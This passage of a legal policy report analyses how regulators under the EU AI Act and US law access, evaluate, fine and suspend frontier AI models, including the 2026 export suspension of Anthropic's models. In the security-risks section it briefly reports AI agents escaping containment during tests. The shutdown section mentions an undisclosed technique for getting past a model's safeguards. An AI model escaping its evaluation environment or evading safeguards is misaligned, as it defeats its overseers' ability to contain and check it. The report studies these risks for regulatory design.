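Deeper access helps less with a disputed compute declaration. The weights would confirm the number of parameters (P), one of the two variables in the 6 × P × D estimate, but they don't record the number of training tokens (D) or how heavily the chips were used. Article 2's non-exhaustive list includes the infrastructure that hosts the model but does not mention the cluster that trained it.

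Under Article 2(3), the Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the test questions might train its model to answer them well, and the results would then reflect that training.

### The experts and the developer's objections

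The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. Under Article 3, it has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the two have had contracts over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban might leave nobody to appoint, because qualified evaluators are scarce and many of them work for the developers.

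Under Article 4, the Commission may build a standing list through an open call with published criteria. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use ordinary public procurement.

A developer can submit reasoned observations that an expert lacks independence, competence or the ability to work objectively. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the point, but it doesn't have to. Article 3 doesn't pause the evaluation while the Commission decides, and no outside body hears the objection. This is weak protection for a company that believes a rival's recent contractor is about to study its source code. A short pause, with a decision by an official who had no part in the appointment, would be a small burden.

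### Whether access is more intrusive than a search

Examining a model through an API is far less intrusive than searching an office. The developer gets notice and reasons, and it should usually also have at least ten working days to comment before the decision, under a general rule of EU product law that the Act extends to these developers. The Commission cannot take access by force, because police cannot make a company's engineers issue a login the way they can open a locked room. A developer that thinks the request is unlawful can refuse and challenge the resulting fine, though this is expensive.

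A competition inspection typically lasts a few days, and the company's lawyers can follow the inspectors and keep a list of what they copy. An evaluation with access to the weights and employee-level permissions could run for weeks, and the developer may have to switch off the records that would show what the evaluators did. Evaluators who leave with the weights also have the developer's product, while inspectors in a cartel case leave with emails about the business.

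Most of the reasons for requiring a warrant don't apply to a request for model access. The developer has notice and can object for itself. A written decision sets the scope, which was one purpose of the warrant in *Barlow's*. EU law allows a similar power over business premises, through Article 20 inspections, as long as review afterwards is thorough.

But two of the reasons carry over. No later ruling can undo a leak, and hosting infrastructure may contain the conversations of millions of users, who have no notice of the request and no chance to object. The Court of Justice required prior review for mixed-use devices because their contents can reveal so much about a person's private life, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. *Imagens Médicas Integradas* was about national competition authorities, so it doesn't settle the matter for the AI Office. But the Charter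 also binds the Commission, and a developer would have a serious argument that officials need approval from a court or an independent body before reading those conversations. The Commission could avoid the problem by excluding user data from its access decisions.

American law would probably treat public and employee-level access to a model differently. Under *Barlow's*, an inspector may look at whatever the public can see, so an official could presumably test a released model through its public interface. If the developer objected, employee-level access would first need a warrant or another opportunity for review, because the Court refused to treat employees' access as permission for the government to enter. A developer might also argue that a forced disclosure takes its property without compensation. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, considers AI companies particularly likely to bring such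 claims because they rely heavily on trade secrets, but describes the law as uncertain.

### What a court can review

A developer normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul an access decision. Filing doesn't suspend the decision, so to block access in the meantime the developer must also ask the court's president for a temporary halt. To get one, it must show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the main judgment. EU judges have sometimes accepted that revealing business secrets would cause such harm, and a developer seems to have a strong argument that letting officials take away a copy of its model's weights would too.

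The court could then check whether the Commission had a proper ground under Article 92, and whether it needed that level of access for its stated purpose. *Deutsche Bahn* suggests that the court could also check whether the evaluators used their access to look for something else. But the logging power can leave a judge with no reliable record of what happened, if the developer has switched off its logs and the evaluators keep incomplete ones. That weakens the case for not requiring a judge's approval beforehand, because much of the justification is that a judge can review the evaluation afterwards. The regulation doesn't specify who should keep a record instead.

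One solution is for evaluators to keep an encrypted log that neither they nor the developer can alter, with the key held by a third party. A court could open the log if a dispute arose, which would give the judge evidence without showing the developer the test questions.

### Security risks

A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 400 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Developers guard against theft partly by limiting who can reach the weights and how fast data can leave their systems. Each evaluator with access is another person a thief could bribe or hack, and the safety of a copy on an outside expert's computers depends on how secure those computers are.

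The regulation requires the Commission to assess, before appointing an expert, whether the expert has or can use information security protocols. Experts must then maintain appropriate protocols and keep what they learn confidential. These rules require care but set no minimum security standard, and a developer of a leading model will probably have stronger protection than a small evaluation firm could afford. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that badly scoped or insecure monitoring of computing workloads could expose sensitive commercial information.

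Switching off the logs adds to the danger because companies usually detect a stolen password from unusual activity in their records. An intruder posing as an evaluator would be using the one account that nobody at the developer is watching. The model could also escape during the test, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have done. An evaluator who gives an unfiltered model the tools to act on its own takes the same risk, perhaps with less experience of containing the model.

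The simplest precaution is to leave the weights where they are. Evaluators can bring their tests to a sealed part of the developer's own data centre, retrain a copy of the model there, and delete it afterwards while both sides watch. The developer has to switch off any logging that would reveal the test questions, but it can keep monitoring network connections out of the sealed area. This arrangement serves nearly every purpose in the table, although a regulator that distrusted the developer would have to check that it had supplied the real model.

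Requests to remove the weights from the developer's systems would then be rare, and requiring a judge's prior approval is least burdensome for rare requests. The Commission would need to explain to the judge why the sealed area wasn't good enough and where the copy would go. If the reason is that the developer has already tampered with a test, she could decide within a day or two.

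## Fines: when the regulator can decide and when a court must

The European Commission's powers to demand records and examine models depend on the threat of a fine, and so do most of the duties to declare, publish and report. The Commission can fine a developer without going to court first, and a court reviews the decision if the developer sues. Under American communications law, the agency names a penalty, but the government has to convince a jury if the company won't pay. Under the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, only a court can impose a penalty, at the request of the state's Attorney General.

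### How the European Commission fines a developer

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a corrective measure. In every case, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Other EU laws often set lower maximums for procedural breaches. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of turnover for breaking its rules but only 1% for a misleading answer. Under the AI Act, the developer in the running example faces the same maximum for withholding its chip logs as for the declaration those logs would prove false.

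The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider the developer's commitments, including those in the EU's voluntary codes of practice, so signing a code may reduce a later fine.

The Commission's power to impose daily fines on AI developers is open to challenge. In competition cases, it can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that the company withholds information. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions "periodic penalty payments" in passing, but the powers it lists include only fines. A developer could argue that the Commission may fine it for refusing to hand over logs, but may not charge it for each day the refusal continues.

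The European Commission set out the procedure in Regulation 2026/1755. Officials can investigate before they formally open proceedings. Before imposing a fine, they must send the developer their preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to answer in writing, a week less than the minimum in EU competition cases. The answer can run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or nearly 40,000 words. Annexes that contain only evidence, such as chip logs, don't count towards this limit. The Commission can extend the deadline if the developer asks in time and gives good reasons, but it may disregard anything that arrives late.

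Fifty pages is plenty for a dispute about arithmetic, but three weeks is tight if the developer needs an outside firm to recount months of logs. The regulation also does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies in competition cases can insist on. An engineer walking officials through the logs for an hour might clear up more than a long brief.

The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential information redacted. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the file without redactions, and they can't pass on what they learn. In exceptional cases, the Commission can keep a document even from them. If the Commission relied on a cloud company's internal records, an outside expert could check the records but couldn't ask the developer's engineers whether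 a figure looked wrong.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct was continuing, from the day it stopped. The five years restart when the Commission requests information or model access, invites the developer to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. Failing to notify the Commission of a model is presumably a breach that continues until the developer does so. A false answer is harder to classify, because a developer can argue that the breach happened on the day it sent the answer. Legislators could prevent that argument by requiring developers to correct false answers, so that the breach lasts until they do.

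If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### What the EU's courts can change

A fine takes effect without a judge's approval, and challenging it in court doesn't suspend it. In competition cases, companies usually pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while the case is pending. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, which should satisfy *Menarini*.

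A company that challenges a fine, however, has to raise its own objections and support them with evidence. The Court of Justice held this in two cartel cases from 2011, *KME* and *Chalkor*. It also held that EU judges must examine the facts and the law in depth and may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to hold back. A challenge also carries a small risk of a higher fine. In 2007, the EU's lower court raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF, though only by €54,000 on about €35 million.

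The main weakness is how long court review can take. In 2009, the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominant position. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but the Court of Justice sent the case back, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. The Commission then imposed a smaller fine of €376 million for the part of the case that had survived, and in December 2025 the General Court cut that to about €237 million. Intel could withstand a 16-year wait, but for a young developer even the cost of a bank guarantee could be serious, and the company might close before it received a refund.

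### Why the Securities and Exchange Commission lost

The Seventh Amendment prevents US legislators from copying the EU's design unchanged. It preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" over more than $20. Even so, federal agencies used in-house judges to penalise companies for decades.

The Supreme Court restricted the practice in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, had accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading his investors. An in-house judge heard the case, and the agency imposed a $300,000 penalty. An appeals court could review the decision but had to defer to the agency's findings of fact. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury trial.

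The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for Congress on a later case, explains that the remedy mattered most in *Jarkesy*. Civil penalties are a form of punishment that traditionally belonged to courts with juries. The charge also closely resembled common-law fraud. Agencies may decide some matters of "public rights", such as immigration and public benefits, without a jury, but the Court refused to extend that exception to a claim so close to fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might call more than 200 statutes into question.

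Suppose a federal law required compute declarations, and a developer reported 8 × 10^25 operations for a run that used 1.3 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. If the developer knew the true figure, the charge would look a lot like fraud, and an agency couldn't impose the penalty alone. Late filing, by contrast, has no obvious equivalent in the common law. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let the federal workplace safety agency penalise employers without a jury for breaking technical safety standards, and the Court distinguished that case in *Jarkesy* without overruling it.

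Congress might therefore let an agency fine developers for late filings itself, but require a jury trial for those accused of lying. This would be risky, because the Court said in *Jarkesy* that it would treat the exception with care, and a developer could argue that any dispute over a wrong figure amounts to an accusation of misrepresentation.

### Why the Federal Communications Commission won

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) offers a safer model. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telecoms. Until 2019, AT&T and Verizon sold customers' location data, through intermediaries, to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. One buyer also served the police, who were supposed to upload a warrant or similar document before locating a phone. Press reports in 2018 revealed that a Missouri sheriff had obtained the data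 by uploading irrelevant documents.

In 2020 the FCC sent AT&T and Verizon notices with its allegations and proposed penalties, and it considered their written replies. In 2024 it ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both carriers paid, then argued in different appeals courts that they should have had a jury, and AT&T won while Verizon lost.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Seventh Amendment doesn't dictate when in a dispute a jury must be involved, as long as a company can insist on one before its legal obligations are settled. The Court relied on a 1915 case about railway charges, in which an agency could order a railway to pay damages but the customer could collect only by winning a jury trial.

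The FCC's orders met that test because of four features of the statute:

- The FCC cannot collect. It has no power to seize assets or place a claim on property, and only a lawsuit by the Department of Justice can make the company pay.
- Refusing to pay costs nothing extra. The company owes no further penalty and no interest.
- The FCC cannot hold an unpaid order against the company in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. It can consider the underlying facts again, but the company can contest them afresh.
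- If the Department sues, the company gets a jury trial de novo, in which it can also challenge the FCC's reading of the law.

The SEC's scheme in *Jarkesy* lacked these protections. The SEC could take money from a person's wages or tax refunds, and if it went to court to enforce an order, the court could not reconsider whether he had broken the law.

The carriers also argued that an official finding of guilt damages a company's reputation even if the company never pays the fine. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that an indictment does the same, yet a defendant has no right to a jury trial before being indicted. The Court is right about the Seventh Amendment, but a developer may still feel it has to settle if its customers read that a federal agency has found it guilty of lying, whatever the order's legal status.

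Justice Clarence Thomas accepted the Court's view of how such orders should work in future, but he dissented because he thought AT&T and Verizon had not been treated that way. The FCC had ordered that payment "shall be made" within 30 days and had insisted that it could impose penalties without going to court. Several courts had refused to let companies challenge the FCC's legal conclusions in a collection suit, and no carrier had ever had a jury trial in one. The two carriers paid under protest, as most companies did, and the government later told them that payment had been voluntary. Thomas would have let them choose again whether to pay. His account of what they could reasonably have known is persuasive, and the majority left open whether the orders had misled them and whether they could get their money back.

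### What a new AI statute could copy

Congress could copy the FCC's four features into a law on AI developers almost unchanged. For the false declaration of 8 × 10^25, the regulator would send the developer a notice with its own calculation, read the reply, and issue an order with a proposed penalty. The developer could pay, or wait for a trial at which the government would have to prove the true figure. Because of what happened to AT&T and Verizon, the order should say plainly that the developer needn't pay until a court rules against it.

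Other federal agencies already use similar procedures, and a brief cited by Congressional Research Service analysts counted at least 11 statutes that provide for them. One, covering hydropower, lets the energy regulator propose a penalty and then sue if the company hasn't paid within 60 days. The analysts see a drawback in the FCC's version because the Department of Justice can decline to sue. *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement*, a commentary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, noted that the Department had issued no formal policy on these cases since the ruling. Congress could avoid relying on the Department by giving the AI regulator its own power to sue.

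The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) describes the choice companies now face when the FCC fines them. If they pay and appeal, a court reviews the agency's record without a jury and defers to its findings of fact. If they refuse to pay, they get a full trial, but it may come years later or never. The firm thinks this uncertainty still gives the FCC considerable leverage. It also advises companies to preserve more evidence than the agency asks for, because a jury may judge their conduct more broadly. The extra evidence would be useful in a compute dispute, where much depends on old logs.

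Delay also makes the penalty cheaper. The Department has five years from the order to sue, and no interest runs in the meantime. If a developer earns 10% a year on its money, paying a $100 million penalty five years late costs it the equivalent of about $62 million paid on time. Congress couldn't safely add interest, because the lack of interest helped to save the FCC's scheme, but it could raise the maximum penalty.

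### Leaving the penalty to the courts

California leaves the whole decision to a court. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a missing or non-compliant document, a false statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. The original bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

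New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's office when it announced the deal on the law in December 2025.

Leaving the decision to a court protects developers from a regulator that is both investigator and judge. The Attorney General must prove every fact, and the developer pays nothing until it loses. But the official who receives the reports is usually not the one who sues. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but has to persuade another department that a serious incident is worth a lawsuit. The developer may not get a jury, because the Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states. In 2020, California's Supreme Court held that companies have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under its unfair competition and false advertising laws.

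Fines set per violation can add up to large sums. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. But an AI developer that fails to publish one framework has probably committed only one violation, however long the framework is missing, because the California statute sets no daily fine.

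The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a federal bill drawn up by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Developers that broke its transparency and reporting rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. The largest developers would face the same rate for obstructing the outside verifiers they must hire. The US Attorney General, or a state Attorney General who had signed up to receive the reports, could sue for the penalty and for a court order to comply. IAPP's *A view from DC*, discussing an earlier draft, described the daily rate as a vast expansion of the caps in state law. The bill would also replace much of that law by barring states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits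 and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

The bill handles false compute figures badly because large developers wouldn't have to report compute in either their disclosure statement or their transparency report. The disclosure statement would cover only their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the ban on knowingly false statements would apply to the transparency report. A developer that hid a run above 10^26 operations would therefore be liable for the duties it skipped as a result, but not for the lie. A separate clause sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to register.

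### When the fine is too small

A company that cares only about money will hide a training run if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To deter concealment, a law needs

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the developer is caught and made to pay, F is the fine, and G is the gain. This is simpler than the formula for repeated dealings earlier in the report, and it suits a single large run.

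Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue hides a run for a year. It skips the evaluations and launches two months early, which is worth $200 million. If p is 25%, the fine has to exceed $800 million. The table applies each law's maximum penalty to this example.

| Law | What a court or regulator might count | Highest penalty | Expected cost at p = 25% | p needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
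| EU AI Act | 3% of revenue | $600 million | $150 million | 33% |
| California | One framework, one transparency report and four quarterly summaries | $6 million | $1.5 million | No p is enough |
| New York | The same six documents, five of them as later violations | $16 million | $4 million | No p is enough |
| FRONTIER Act | One missing document for 365 days | $365 million | $91 million | 55% |
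| FRONTIER Act | Three missing documents for 365 days | $1.1 billion | $274 million | 18% |
| FRONTIER Act | Failure to register for 365 days | $3.65 million | $0.9 million | No p is enough |

The state penalties alone are far too low to deter a developer of this size. Even if the Attorney General caught every offender, six violations in California would cost less than a day's revenue. There is a case for low penalties, though. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On that view, publicity provides much of the deterrence, and a developer that breaks a published promise is punished mainly through lost customers and lawsuits. But concealment that nobody discovers has neither consequence, and the state laws do little to help officials discover it.

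The EU's maximum fine falls slightly short in the example. At p = 25%, it deters violations that gain a company less than 0.75% of annual turnover, or about three days' sales. It is much weaker against a company that has raised billions of dollars and sold very little. A developer with $50 million in revenue faces a maximum of €15 million, so its expected fine is less than €4 million, even if its training run cost a hundred times that. Legislators could fix this by basing the cap on the higher of turnover and spending on AI development. The FRONTIER Act already uses both to decide which developers count as large.

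Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. In 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information when it bought WhatsApp. The fine was less than 0.5% of Facebook's turnover, although the law allowed up to 1% for each of two infringements. AT&T's $57 million fine was about 0.05% of its annual revenue.

The FRONTIER Act's daily rate is a better penalty for concealment than a flat sum, because it grows for as long as the developer keeps the secret. Its effect depends on how a court counts violations. In the example, the expected cost is less than half the gain if the judge treats the missing documents as one violation, but concealment becomes unprofitable if she counts three. A statute should specify how to count violations and not leave a difference of $730 million to a judge.

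Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the minimum penalty in another federal bill, $1 million a day for deploying a model without government evaluation, as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. Officials would easily notice the deployment of a well-known model, so p would be close to 100%. But $1 million is less than 2% of what the developer in the example earns in a day. If the model brought in a tenth of the developer's revenue, the company could pay the minimum penalty every day and still keep most of the money from the model.

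The choice between the three designs also changes p. Suppose the regulator discovers a hidden run half the time. If it can fine the developer itself, and four in five fines survive in court, p is 40%. If the Department of Justice sues in only seven out of ten cases, and juries agree in seven out of ten of those, p is about 25%. With these invented numbers, a $600 million maximum would deter the $200 million gain under the EU's design but not under the FCC's. The extra steps also stop mistaken penalties, but a legislature that adds them needs a higher maximum or better detection to get the same deterrence.

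Improving detection is often cheaper than relying on larger fines. If the regulator doubles the probability of detection, p, by checking declarations against cloud invoices, it halves the fine it needs. Very large fines also frighten honest developers. A careful company with a 1% risk of a wrongful $800 million penalty would face an expected cost of $8 million, and might respond by staying out of the market or hiding its mistakes. The EU's requirement of intention or negligence helps, but the regulator should also need stronger evidence for a fine near the maximum.

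### Criminal liability for lies

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders rather than on the person who signed a false declaration. She may have expected a bonus or promotion for an early launch, and may have left before the company pays the fine. Criminal law can punish her directly, and a prison sentence can't be transferred to her employer.

In the United States, much of this law already exists. Knowingly and wilfully lying to a federal agency about something material is a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. If Congress required developers to send compute declarations to the Department of Commerce, a deliberate lie in one would be a crime under that law. The company could be convicted too, and the general federal rule allows a fine of up to twice its gain. By the formula above, that fine is enough only if the chance of conviction is over 50%. Trahan's office mentions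 criminal penalties under the FRONTIER Act only for wilful violations of emergency orders. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the maximum penalty for those violations as ten years in prison.

The EU's AI Act creates no criminal offence for these developers, though forging a record might still be a crime under a member state's own law.

Proving what an executive knew is hard. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. Five of his former finance chiefs testified against him, but the jury acquitted him of every charge in 2005.

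One answer is to drop the need to prove knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the breach and hadn't done so. He was fined only $250. Convicting an executive on that basis because an engineer miscounted chips would be harsh, and imprisoning her for it would be unjust.

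Under the UK's Online Safety Act, which takes a middle course, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is responsible for its answers to a demand for information. If the company withholds the information or knowingly gives false answers, and the named manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this, she commits an offence and can go to prison for up to two years. This would suit compute declarations well, because the manager would have a personal reason to ask where the 40% utilisation figure came from, and a defence if she asked and her staff lied to her.

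The threat of prison gives people a reason to stay silent. An engineer who would otherwise have explained the logs to a regulator may, on her lawyer's advice, use her right not to incriminate herself. American cartel law deals with this by promising immunity to the first company to confess, along with employees who cooperate. A similar promise to the first engineer who reports a false declaration would make detection more likely. The more people who knew the true figure, the harder it would be for the company to trust them all to keep quiet.

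## Suspending a model by government order, with review afterwards

A developer can pay a fine and keep its model running, but a suspended model stops working for everyone who relies on it. If officials may need to act within hours, the simplest design is to let them suspend the model first and have the courts review the decision afterwards. In June 2026 the US government did roughly this to two leading models, using an export law that Congress had not written with AI models in mind.

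### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on, it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

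An order aimed at foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because the company couldn't tell who was foreign. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical account from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people sign up with little more than an email address and can disguise their location with a cheap privacy tool.

The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Sacks said that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

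Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a small number of minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. It added that the government had described its evidence only verbally.

On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce lifted the controls on both models but kept the option of reimposing them. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

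Negotiation therefore fixed one flaw faster than a lawsuit could have. But no judge or independent body ever had to decide whether that flaw justified switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and often follows them with public rules.

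*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce used these grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented.

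A deeper problem is that using a model over the internet may not involve any export. When someone in Paris sends a question to Fable, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and Anthropic sends back only the answer. Commerce published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated this kind of remote software use as outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

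For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt releases neither controlled technology nor source code. The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the export rules exclude object code, the compiled form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source. Distillation is harder and less certain than that, so it would be odd if it made answering prompts a deemed export.

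Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's legal framework at least plausible and suggested another legal basis. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be technology. The Harvard essay accepts that this argument would avoid the question of release, but notes that the letter required a licence for the models and didn't mention their answers.

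A control on the weights alone would have had the strongest legal basis, but it would have achieved little because customers never receive the weights. It would have stopped Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company may have needed to repair the safeguards.

There is still a case for what Commerce did. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) described a fast and sweeping suspension as the cautious choice if officials believed that foreign users could unlock dangerous cyber abilities. On that view, the government stops the export first and settles the technical argument later. That is a respectable reason for acting before a court does, as long as someone independent settles the argument afterwards.

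### What review was open

The Administrative Procedure Act normally sets the procedures federal agencies must follow and lets a company harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside. But the U.S. Code exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of those procedural rules and from the sections on court review.

A company can challenge the order only by arguing that it violates the Constitution or that the agency acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument is difficult to win, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass. A judge hearing either argument would not ordinarily ask whether Fable was dangerous enough to justify the order.

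Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. The controls were lifted a week later. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the company dropped the case once access had returned.

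American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended, if such disputes always end too quickly for a ruling and are likely to affect the same party again. Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Legion argue that its case qualified. But Legion withdrew, and no court has ruled on whether export law covers the remote use of a model.

The letter also went out without some checks inside the government. At a July hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told members of Congress that there had been no need to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes such assessments. Commerce has not published an assessment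 that would let outsiders test his claim.

Members of both parties were uneasy. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to the Commerce Secretary, had already called the order a significant new use of export powers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

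When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to join its voluntary scheme for sharing models before release, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't take part. A power that no court has examined can therefore influence developers even when the government isn't using it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

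Three months before the shutdown, another part of the government, the Pentagon, had also acted against Anthropic, designating it a supply-chain risk in letters dated 3 March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) described this as the first such label applied to an American company. The two sides had been arguing over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models.

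According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the designation stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon. It doesn't suspend a model, but it shows how courts respond when the executive has already acted and the developer asks them to intervene.

Because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, Anthropic's challenges went to two courts. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), it challenged the designation under title 10 of the U.S. Code in California and the one under title 41 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both cases on 9 March.

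Judge Rita Lin ruled first. On 26 March, 17 days after the filing, she issued a preliminary injunction blocking the title 10 designation while the case continued. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, she saw evidence that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, and called that "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also thought the designation was probably unlawful because the Pentagon hadn't shown that a company insisting on contract limits might later sabotage the military's systems. The government appealed on 2 April.

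The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the title 41 designation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that on 8 April three judges refused to pause it, although they thought Anthropic was likely to suffer some irreparable harm. They gave more weight to the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict than to what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

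The court promised to move quickly and heard arguments in May, 10 weeks after Anthropic filed. The company's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have stopped buying the model, and that the law required it to try such milder measures first. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) described the judges as doubtful. Anthropic was still fighting the label when the export letter arrived in June.

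Lin's ruling suggests that a court reviewing an order afterwards can uncover a bad motive within weeks, something a judge approving a one-sided application beforehand would rarely do. But the D.C. Circuit's order suggests that a court may leave a national security decision in place even when it expects the company to suffer harm that money can't repair. Courts would be even more reluctant to undo the suspension of a model, because officials would say that lives were at risk and few judges would want to switch the model back on before hearing the evidence.

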